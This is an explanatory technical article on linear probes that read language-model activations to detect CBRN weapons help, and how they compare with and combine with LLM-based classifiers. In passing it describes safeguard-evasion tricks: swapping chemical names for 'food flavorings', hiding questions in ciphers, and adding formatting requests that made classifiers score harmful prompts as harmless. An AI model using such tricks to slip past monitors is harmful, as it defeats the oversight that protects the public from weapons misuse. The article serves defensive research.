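# Detecting harmful content with linear probes on model activations, alone and combined with LLM-based classifiers

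## What a probe reads, what a text classifier reads, and what each costs

A linear probe is a small classifier that scores a text using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use probes to detect conversations in which a user is getting dangerous help, above all with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The more familiar tool is an LLM-based classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. Running a second model on every conversation noticeably raises the cost of operating a commercial chatbot. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses computations that the protected model, the one that talks to the user, already performs.

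### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with about 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), is a convenient example because *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) prints its whole architecture. Its table has about 262,000 entries, each a list of 5,376 numbers. The list for each token then passes through 62 layers in order. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a small network that transforms each token's list separately. The layer outputs a new list of 5,376 numbers for each token, which goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

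An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so an exchange of 800 tokens produces 800 × 62 = 49,600 activations. In text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation can carry information only about the text up to and including its own token. The word "culture" gets the same numbers from the embedding table whether the earlier words are about opera or anthrax. By the middle layers, its activations in the two cases can differ a good deal because attention has mixed in information from those earlier words.

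A model computes activations to predict the next token. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as normally "used, then discarded". A probe reuses them to detect harmful content before they are discarded.

### The probe's score

Write $h$ for an activation of $d$ numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each of those numbers, which together make up $w$, and one constant $b$. It computes

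$$z = w\cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The raw score $z$ is the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a model's activations were only three numbers long, and the probe had weights $w = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ -0.4)$ and constant $b = -0.5$. For a token with $h = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$, the logit is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.6$, and $\sigma(0.6)$ gives a probability of harm of about 65%. For another token with $h = (-1,\ 0.5,\ 2)$, the logit is −1.95 and the probability is about 12%. The probe only needs a weighted sum that tends to be higher on harmful text, so no single activation has to indicate harm by itself.

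*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. It also joins the activations of several layers into one list and gives each number in the list a weight. On Gemma 3 27B, a one-layer probe would have 5,377 trainable parameters, and an all-layer probe would have 333,313. Training adjusts only these parameters and does not change the protected model.

Some researchers use the word "probe" more loosely. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports good results on three harm benchmarks with probes of 12.6 million parameters on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It concludes that safety information is already linearly separable in the model, meaning that a weighted sum can extract it. That may be right, but good results from a detector thousands of times larger than a one-layer linear probe are weak evidence for it.

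### Why a weighted sum might be enough

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to see what information could easily be extracted from each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, and took their measurements without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error rate at naming the object in a picture fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer measured.

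A network's layers can't add information about an image that its pixels lacked, but they can rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could decode it quickly enough to escape the lion. So when a linear probe works well, the large network has already done the difficult processing.

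In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to safety-related concepts in language models, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They ran a model on pairs of texts, took the difference between the two activations in each pair, and extracted the main direction along which those differences varied. A new activation's score is its dot product with that direction, the same operation as $w\cdot h$ above. Finding the direction required no labels, and between 5 and 128 example texts were typically enough. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around popular misconceptions, choosing answers by this score gave Llama 2 chat models an average accuracy of about 57 to 61%, depending on the example texts. The standard method, which picks the answer with the highest probability under the model, gave 32%. At least for truthfulness, then, the activations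 held information that the standard method missed.

Zou and colleagues note that such a score shows a correlation between activations and a concept, and that establishing causation requires further experiments that alter the activations. Anthropic goes well beyond a correlation when it compares a probe's signal to the model's "gut intuitions". A working harm probe shows that some weighted sum of activations separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, but that sum could be tracking topic or tone instead of harm.

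### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of jailbreaks that asked for chemical-weapons information. With refusal training alone, the model blocked 14% of them.

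A second comparison in the same work, using prompts from red-teamers whom Anthropic paid to try to defeat its safeguards, gave a similar result. A version of the model without refusal training gave a substantially harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts, and refusal training lowered that only to 14%. The 16% is low because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even full compliance produced answers of little use. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the effect of training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

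A separate detector can catch harmful texts that the refusal training misses, but it also makes errors. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has harmless purposes, so even with a small FPR, most of the flagged texts can be harmless. For example, if 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and an FPR of 0.38% flags 95 harmful conversations and about 3,800 harmless ones.

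### Classifiers that read the text

LLM-based classifiers differ in which part of the conversation they read. An input classifier reads the user's prompt. An output classifier reads the model's answer and can do so token by token, which lets the system stop the answer partway through. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together.

Cunningham and colleagues moved to exchange classifiers because attackers had found ways to exploit the separation between input and output classifiers. One trick is to have the model replace the names of chemicals with "food flavorings". The output then looks like a recipe, and only someone who has also read the prompt can tell what it is for. In red-teaming, the pair of input and output classifiers had 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 queries, while a single exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 and used about 50% more compute. These counts are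 so small that if the two systems had the same true failure rate, a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The food-flavoring trick therefore supports the design better than the counts do.

A probe gets this advantage without processing any extra text. When the protected model writes its answer, the activation at each new token already depends on the whole prompt, so a probe that runs during the answer is an exchange classifier.

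A text classifier can be a general-purpose model prompted with instructions to judge the text, or a model fine-tuned for the task by further training on labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most jailbreaks, refused the fewest ordinary requests and cost the least. Some of the savings came from using a smaller model, but that model needed fine-tuning to outperform the larger one.

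The fine-tuned output classifier is similar to a probe. Its final linear layer converts the classifier's own activations into a harm score at every token. A probe applies the same step to activations that the protected model computed for another purpose, whereas fine-tuning changes all the layers underneath so that their activations suit the task. Those layers account for most of the operator's cost for an LLM-based classifier.

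### The first Constitutional Classifiers and the search for something cheaper

The system that Sharma and colleagues built is named after its "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model generated the training examples from these rules. The system's input and output classifiers both read text. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of jailbreaks, and adding the two classifiers raised that to over 95%. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

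The work is also known for more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a domain. The red-teamers were testing an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic and could not have been deployed. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

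Sharma and colleagues mentioned linear probes as an alternative to their classifiers, but thought it unclear whether methods based on a model's internals could be as robust. The classifiers' overhead of nearly a quarter was a good reason to test this. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. Their better probes detected harmful prompts more accurately than a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the protected model, and less accurately than one that uses 9%. They put the probe's compute at 0.1%, an illustrative figure because Anthropic keeps its architectures confidential. A cruder probe, which averaged over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, which uses 0.6%.

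These results are encouraging for a method that uses so little compute, but the authors raise a large reservation. The human attackers whose prompts were used in the test had been attacking other classifiers, never a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this work as part of a wider shift from using probes as diagnostic tools to using them as active safety monitors.

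### Operations per token

Open models allow a more exact comparison. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe on all $L$ layers of a model with activations of width $d$ needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$, since each parameter is also used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, at 377,000 operations per token, with a small separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, at about 8 billion.

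The first figure is wrong. It assumes 46 layers of width 4,096, but Ji's printout shows 62 layers of width 5,376, and the model's configuration file, which a user posted on Hugging Face, has the same values. The previous model, Gemma 2 27B, does have 46 layers, according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, so the authors may have confused the two models. The second figure agrees with the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which lists 3,209 million parameters for the 4B model plus 675 million in its token table, not counting the part that handles images.

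| Computation for one token | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe, as published | 2 × 46 × 4,096 | 376,832 |
| All-layer probe, corrected | 2 × 62 × 5,376 | 666,624 |
| Separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B | 2 × 3.88 billion | about 7.8 billion |
| Protected model, Gemma 3 27B | 2 × 27.0 billion | about 54 billion |

After the correction, the classifier uses about 12,000 times as much compute as the probe, not the roughly 21,000 times that the published figures imply. The argument still holds, since the classifier adds about 14% to the protected model's compute and the probe adds about one part in 80,000. The $2N$ rule also leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text, so the real gap is wider on long conversations. Anthropic estimates that even its later system, which combines a probe with an LLM-based classifier, adds only about 1%.

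Operation counts leave out some practical differences. The serving software has to access the activations while the model runs, and an operator may want to run many probes at once for many kinds of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026), which also argues that probes add little computation because the activations already exist, treats serving them as a separate engineering problem and stress-tests a design with 1,000 probes running together. Probes also give scores sooner, because a probe's score is ready as the protected model produces each token, while a separate classifier lags at least one pass behind.

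The main drawback of a probe is that it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. An operator who replaces that model has to train a new probe but can keep using the same LLM-based classifier, because it reads the model's text. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

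## Labelling examples and training the probe

To train a probe, developers collect example texts and label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0). Training then adjusts the probe's weights so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The probe therefore reproduces the definition of harm used to label the examples, including any gaps in that definition.

### Writing down what counts as harmful

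The main studies of CBRN probes take their labels from a constitution like the one Sharma and colleagues wrote for their classifiers. Its restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Its permitted categories include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals. The list also supplies harmless training examples that are close to the boundary between permitted and restricted content.

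That boundary is hard to draw because legitimate science and weapons work share vocabulary. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker may both ask how to keep a virus stable in storage. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace many false alarms from existing probes to sensitive terms in harmless conversations. Their instructions for a biology classifier give a workable rule: a conversation is harmful if it links biological agents to deliberate harm, or if it gives actionable guidance for acquiring, modifying or delivering a weapon, even under a hypothetical or academic framing. It is harmless if its purpose is clearly medical, educational or defensive and it contains no attack guidance. People applying this rule can still disagree about whether guidance is actionable or a purpose is clear.

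Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured how much such disagreements affect labels. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and they tested harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, but not weapons. On 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, switching between definitions of non-violent crime changed 20.9% to 58.7% of the labels. For hate speech, which most definitions capture in a sentence, the range was 0.3% to 2.0%.

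Berlin and Swanda then gave people and language models the same detailed constitution for each category (the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines). Three people disagreed about non-violent crime on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models from different companies disagreed on 84. For harassment the figures were close, at 43 and 38. This is decent evidence for letting models apply long written rules, but it doesn't show that their labels are accurate. Berlin and Swanda had refined the constitutions by rewriting them where models disagreed about conversations, which favors wording that models interpret the same way. They tested on separate data, but all three models could still misinterpret a constitution in the same way.

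They also label intent and content separately. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. Probe studies differ in what they label. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues labelled prompts by what the user was trying to obtain, so a perfect probe would flag the nerve agent request whatever the model did next. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses one label for a whole exchange, based on whether it contains harmful content that requires refusal. The constitution behind the 2025 prompts also restricts teaching the model a new cipher. Attackers can use a cipher to hide a biological question, so a "harmful" label can mean evasion as well as weapons content.

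### Which weapons the published results cover

The four kinds of CBRN weapon rest on quite different science. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines chemical weapons as those that harm through toxic reactions in the body, biological weapons through living organisms or the toxins that come from them, radiological weapons through ionizing radiation or contamination, and nuclear weapons through the energy of fission or fusion. The steps that lead to a weapon differ too. The framework's nuclear scenario includes transport and crossing a border, which would rarely come up in training data about pathogens, so a probe that works on biology might miss such conversations.

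Published results cover the four kinds of weapon unevenly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested only biology, and He and colleagues report biology and chemistry separately. The constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers all four, but the paper pools the results. A brief search found no probe studies with separate radiological or nuclear results.

Pooling results across topics can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The best probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* misses about 1.4% of harmful exchanges overall. It could have that miss rate and still miss every exchange about radiological weapons, if those made up 1% of the harmful exchanges in the test set.

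Even the biology and chemistry examples are not clearly separated. About 7,000 of the harmful examples in He and colleagues' biology tests come from the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes them as CBRN-related. Either those attacks were mostly about biology, or the biology results partly measure detection of other kinds of content.

### Building a training set

Conversations in which someone gets help with a weapon are rare, so developers have language models write most of the harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues start with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. It writes queries for each category in the constitution and then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers then translate the texts, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks to vary the wording while keeping the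 meaning. Each text gets its label from the category it was generated for, so nobody has to read and judge it.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of this data, consisting of 70,000 prompts generated by Claude 3.5 models. The prompts are split evenly between harmful and harmless, which is convenient for training, but real traffic is almost entirely harmless. If a probe trained on them gives a set of real conversations a score of 50%, that doesn't mean that half of those conversations are harmful, so operators have to choose the threshold using realistic traffic.

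For chemistry, He and colleagues built their set more systematically. They used language models to split Sharma and colleagues' chemical constitution into single rules and to write a list of expert and amateur personas. They then combined every rule with every persona and with situations from a catalogue of persuasion techniques, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For example, 50 rules, 20 personas and 10 situations would give 10,000 combinations. For each combination, the generator wrote one query that asked for prohibited information and one legitimate question on a related topic.

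The pairing matters because a linear probe will use any feature that separates the two labels. If only the harmful queries involved role-play, the probe could score well by detecting role-play. The two queries in a pair share the same persona and situation, so these carry no information about the label. Pairing can't remove every such shortcut, since a generator may still write harmful queries in a slightly different style from harmless ones.

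An early Anthropic experiment, reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), shows how badly classifiers can fail when they learn an incidental pattern in synthetic data. The researchers trained linear classifiers on synthetic prompts about biological weapons. Instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic keywords, appeared mostly in the harmless prompts, and the classifiers treated them as strong evidence of harmlessness. The researchers then took 300 prompts that the classifiers had correctly scored as harmful and made three versions of each, adding a different formatting request to each version. The classifiers scored almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary, but the shift is large enough to need little statistical support.

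### The training objective

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the probe is, and probe studies generally use binary cross-entropy. For a text with label $y$ to which the probe gives a probability of harm $p$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the text is harmful, only the first term remains, and the loss grows as $p$ falls towards 0; if it is harmless, only the second remains, and the loss grows as $p$ rises towards 1. The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for one where $p$ is near 0.5.

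The simplest probe in the work of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trains as follows:

1. Run the protected model on a text and average its activations over all tokens, which gives one list of numbers $h$.
2. Compute the logit $z = w\cdot h + b$ and the probability $p = \sigma(z)$.
3. Compare $p$ with the label using the loss above.
4. Change $w$ and $b$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then move on to the next texts.

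The direction in the last step has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = p-y$$

The three-number probe from the previous section has $w = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ -0.4)$ and $b = -0.5$. For a harmful text with the averaged activation $h = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$, the logit is 0.6, the probability is about 65% and the loss is 0.44. If the text were labelled harmless, the loss would be 1.04. A training step of size 0.1 adds $0.1 \times 0.354 \times h$, or about $(0.071,\ -0.035,\ 0.018)$, to the weights and 0.035 to the constant, where 0.354 is 1 minus the probability. The same text now gets a logit of 0.82 and a probability of about 69%. Harmful texts move the weights towards their own activations and harmless texts move them away, and over many examples the weights settle where these changes roughly balance.

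This method is logistic regression. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call it "linear regression", but their formula uses the sigmoid and the cross-entropy loss. For a probe that reads one averaged activation, the loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

Overfitting is a bigger worry. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would have 333,313 parameters, more than four for every prompt in a set of 70,000. With that many, it can usually separate the training examples perfectly even if some of the labels are noise. To limit overfitting, Bricken and colleagues penalized large weights, He and colleagues stopped training based on performance on separate validation data, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues went through their data only once.

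Storing all the activations for an 800-token exchange on Gemma 3 27B takes about 533 megabytes at two bytes per number, so 70,000 such exchanges would need about 37 terabytes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that recomputing activations during training was faster than saving and reloading them, and that several versions of a probe could be trained at once on the same fresh activations.

An operator who wants to stop a harmful answer partway through needs a score at every token, not an average over the finished text. The label, however, covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. If training applies each exchange's label to all of its tokens, the shared opening gets label 1 in one exchange and label 0 in the other, and the probe's best prediction there is a probability of 50%. To avoid this, *Constitutional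 Classifiers++* modifies the loss with smoothing and token weighting.

### Soft labels and the number of examples

Probes can be trained on probabilities instead of 0/1 labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the labels from its synthetic pipeline with probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose activations the probe reads. With a soft label of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the probe also outputs 0.9, a logit of about 2.2. If the label is 1 instead, the loss keeps falling as the logit rises, so training keeps raising the logit even for a text that a careful judge would call borderline.

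Training on hard labels led to similar performance, so an operator can train a probe without a large classifier to serve as a teacher. Hard labels also keep the probe from copying the teacher's mistakes, which is useful if the probe is meant to catch what a classifier misses.

The probe also needed only about a quarter of the exchanges in the full training set, and more examples brought no improvement. The paper doesn't give the size of the full set, so other developers can't use the fraction to work out how many examples to collect. The finding also applies only to more data of the same kind, and the paper suggests that examples closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

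Sometimes a developer has only a few examples of the content to be detected, for instance when red-teamers have just discovered a new kind of attack. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this problem, though with spam and dishonest answers. For spam, they trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B using between 1 and 150 spam emails. They compared a balanced training set with one that kept all 1,750 legitimate emails regardless of the number of spam emails.

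When the training set had only 1 to 10 spam emails, keeping all the legitimate emails in it raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the gain in AUROC disappeared. The researchers also had a language model write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of examples with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but tenfold and twentyfold increases made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the generator's style.

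The title of Tyagi and Heimersheim's paper is more optimistic than its evidence. When they moved the probes from email to text messages, unbalanced training lowered the share of spam caught by about 3 percentage points with 1 to 10 examples and by about 6 with 50 to 150. They also kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly, which removes many of the hardest cases, and they acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern model. For a new jailbreak, keeping plenty of harmless examples seems a sensible default, but this study doesn't show that ten positive examples are enough.

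### One layer or all of them

If a probe uses only one layer, that layer has to be chosen. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) find, for each layer, the direction that best separates the average safe activation from the average unsafe one relative to the spread within each group. They test these directions on 100 validation prompts, keep the layer with the highest AUROC and train an ordinary linear probe on it with 500 examples. The method takes little compute and worked well in several areas on language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, exceeded 0.90 in finance, regulation and law but stayed in the low to mid 0.70s for toxic language. The tests did not cover CBRN.

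*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe joining all layers consistently missed fewer harmful exchanges than probes on fewer layers. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. The all-layer probe had the lowest attack success rate (the share of harmful exchanges that a detector fails to flag), at about 1.4%, or roughly 100 missed exchanges.

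The two results are compatible because the tests behind them used very different standards. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a detector that misclassifies 5% of each has a high F1 score of 0.95, but its FPR is 50 times the 0.1% limit that the all-layer probe had to meet. One layer may hold enough information to separate most cases, while the last few percent may depend on information spread across the others. Reading every layer takes so little compute that an operator with full access to the model has no strong reason to use only one. An operator who can read only one layer probably has some freedom in choosing it, since Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that probe quality stayed high until the final layer.

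### Which numbers to read within a layer

In each layer, the attention step and the small network after it, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), each produce a list of numbers. The layer adds both lists to a running total called the residual stream. A probe can read any of the three, and most earlier probes read the residual stream. He et al. compared all three on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using log-space AUROC, which summarizes the true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lower rates.

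| Model | Biology: best source | Gain over residual stream | Chemistry: best source | Gain over residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | attention | 1.5 points | MLP | 12 points |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP | 3.6 points | MLP | 6.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | attention | 2.4 points | MLP | 10.9 points |

He and colleagues conclude that attention or MLP activations consistently outperform the residual stream. This is true of the better of the two in each case, but neither is best in every case. On biology with Llama, attention beats the MLP by up to 3.5 points and the residual stream by 1.5, so the MLP is about 2 points below the residual stream. Comparing the better of two options with a single alternative also inherently favours the pair. That might explain much of the small gain on biology, but it is unlikely to explain the 12-point gain on chemistry.

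The size of the chemistry gain is a little surprising. These probes read all layers at once, so a linear probe on the residual stream could recover the sum of a layer's attention and MLP outputs by subtracting the residual streams of neighboring layers, though it couldn't separate the two outputs. One possible explanation is that probes rarely learn this subtraction, because neighboring layers of the residual stream are very similar and the useful differences are small. The best source for biology was often not the best for chemistry, so a developer should test all three on the domain in question.

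### Asking the model a question first

A developer can try to gather the relevant information at one token instead of collecting it from every token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a suffix to each prompt, asking the model whether the input contains harmful biological information, and trained a probe on the activation at the end of the suffix. To answer this question, the model's attention has to combine the relevant parts of the prompt. The probe also always uses the activation from the same kind of token, which earlier research had found helpful.

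The suffix probe performed about as well as the paper's best probe without a suffix, which takes a moving average of the scores over the tokens. The suffix probe needs more compute, because the protected model has to process the extra tokens. By the paper's estimate, it uses about 3% as much compute as the model, against an illustrative 0.1% for the moving-average probe. It also adds delay. Both disadvantages would grow in a system that monitors answers as the model writes them, since each new check would require another pass over the suffix. On this evidence, the suffix isn't worth the extra compute and delay, although the evidence comes from one test on one family of models.

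### Sparse-autoencoder features

Before these studies, Bricken and colleagues had tried to improve the probe's inputs with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set (1 million for Claude 3 Sonnet). Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. Classifiers using features did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts about biological weapons, but slightly worse on prompts from a dataset labelled "human".

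The features had a larger advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. Bricken and colleagues could also use the features to see what a classifier relied on, which is how they noticed the problem with academic formatting. They nevertheless called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable where performance matters most. Later comparisons on many other classification tasks found no consistent gain from features, and the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* use the model's activations directly.

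## Scoring long texts and answers still being written

A linear probe gives a logit for every token, but an operator has to make one decision about the whole text, so an aggregation rule combines the logits into a single score. Even a good probe can perform poorly with a poor rule, especially when the harmful part is a small fraction of a long text or when the model is still writing its answer.

### Ways to combine the token scores

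Take a text of 2,000 tokens in which a 20-token passage of weapons instructions gets a logit of +4 and every other token gets −2. The operator flags any text that scores above 0. The simplest rule, the mean, gives

$$\frac{1{,}980\times(-2)+20\times 4}{2{,}000}=-1.94$$

so the text goes through. With these logits, the instructions would have to fill more than a third of the text to bring the mean above 0.

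The maximum catches the passage because it uses only the highest-scoring token. For the same reason, one token can cause a false alarm. Suppose a harmless text of the same length has one token at +10, perhaps the name of a toxin in a history essay. The maximum is then +10, and the operator flags the text even though the other 1,999 tokens all looked harmless.

A softmax-weighted average is a gentler version of the maximum. It gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{z_t}$, so a token at +4 counts about 400 times as much as one at −2:

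$$z_{\text{soft}}=\sum_t w_t z_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_{t'}}}$$

This rule catches the instructions too, but the stray token gets almost all the weight in the harmless text, so the false alarm remains.

Harmful instructions usually run over many tokens in a row. A sliding window exploits this by averaging the last $M$ logits at each position, and the text's score is the highest of these averages:

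$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

With $M=16$, some windows lie entirely inside the instructions and score +4. A window containing the stray token also contains 15 tokens at −2, so its mean score is $(10-30)/16=-1.25$.

An exponential moving average also smooths the scores, but it lets old tokens fade gradually instead of dropping them all at once:

$$m_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

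The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly earlier tokens lose influence on the average. With $\alpha=0.5$, the newest token gets half the weight, so the stray token raises the average from −2 to +4 and causes a false alarm. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same token raises it only to −0.8.

| Rule | Text with 20 harmful tokens | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | +4 | +10 |
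| Softmax-weighted average | +2.8 | +9.9 |
| Highest 16-token average | +4 | −1.25 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | +4 | +4 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.1 | +3.3 | −0.8 |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving average with $\alpha=0.5$, which did best in their preliminary experiments. They averaged probabilities instead of logits, which limits the effect of a stray token because no token can count for more than 1. In the example, their average would peak at 0.56, so a threshold of 0.5 would still produce a false alarm. A threshold of 0.9 would require about four tokens in a row with probabilities near 1.

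Their experiment isolates the effect of aggregation unusually well, because the moving-average probe and the much weaker mean probe had the same training and differed only in how they scored new prompts. The researchers attribute the gap to noise, which can drown out dangerous content that makes up only a small fraction of a long prompt.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

A system that can stop an answer partway through checks the score after every token and acts the first time the score crosses the threshold. In effect, the score of a finished answer is the highest score it reached at any point. Smoothing changes the individual scores, but the highest one still determines whether the system acts.

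A moving average suits streaming because the system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a sliding window needs the last $M$ scores. For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains its probe with a window and runs it with a moving average. The paper doesn't give the value of $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of about 0.12 would give the tokens contributing to the score the same average age as in a 16-token window.

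Smoothing slightly delays a flag. In the example, the moving average with $\alpha=0.5$ crosses 0 at the first harmful token, the one with $\alpha=0.1$ at the fourth, and the 16-token window at the sixth. This delay matters little because a few tokens rarely help an attacker.

A flag that comes hundreds of tokens late is more serious, and the delay can be missing from published results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as blocked if the detector flags it at any point in the answer, even if the user has already received most of the harmful content. The researchers acknowledge that this counting rule may underestimate the attack success rate.

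Taking a maximum also gives longer texts more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each separate 16-token stretch of harmless text has a one in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold. If the stretches were independent, a 2,000-token answer would cause a false alarm about 0.12% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 43% of the time. Real stretches of text are not independent, but a threshold that works on short texts can still fail on long ones.

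### Training when only the whole exchange has a label

Training on averaged activations barely penalizes a probe for a brief spike in harmless text, even though such a spike can set off a streaming detector. Training on the scores at every position makes more sense, but it runs into the problem described earlier. When harmful and harmless exchanges share a harmless opening, ordinary training pushes the opening's logit towards 0, so a detector with a threshold of 0 would be close to flagging an ordinary conversation.

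*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes two changes to the loss. It first smooths the logits with the sliding window. It then computes the binary cross-entropy loss (BCE) at each position and weights these losses by a softmax over the smoothed logits:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\;\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. As $\tau$ approaches 0, only the most suspicious position counts, and when $\tau$ is very large, all positions count about equally. The weights apply to the training losses, so this method differs from scoring a text with a softmax-weighted average.

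In the 2,000-token example, 35 of the 1,985 windows overlap the harmful passage. Equal weights would give these windows under 2% of the total weight, so training would mostly train the probe to score harmless tokens as harmful. The softmax weights give them about 66%, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with little increase in training loss.

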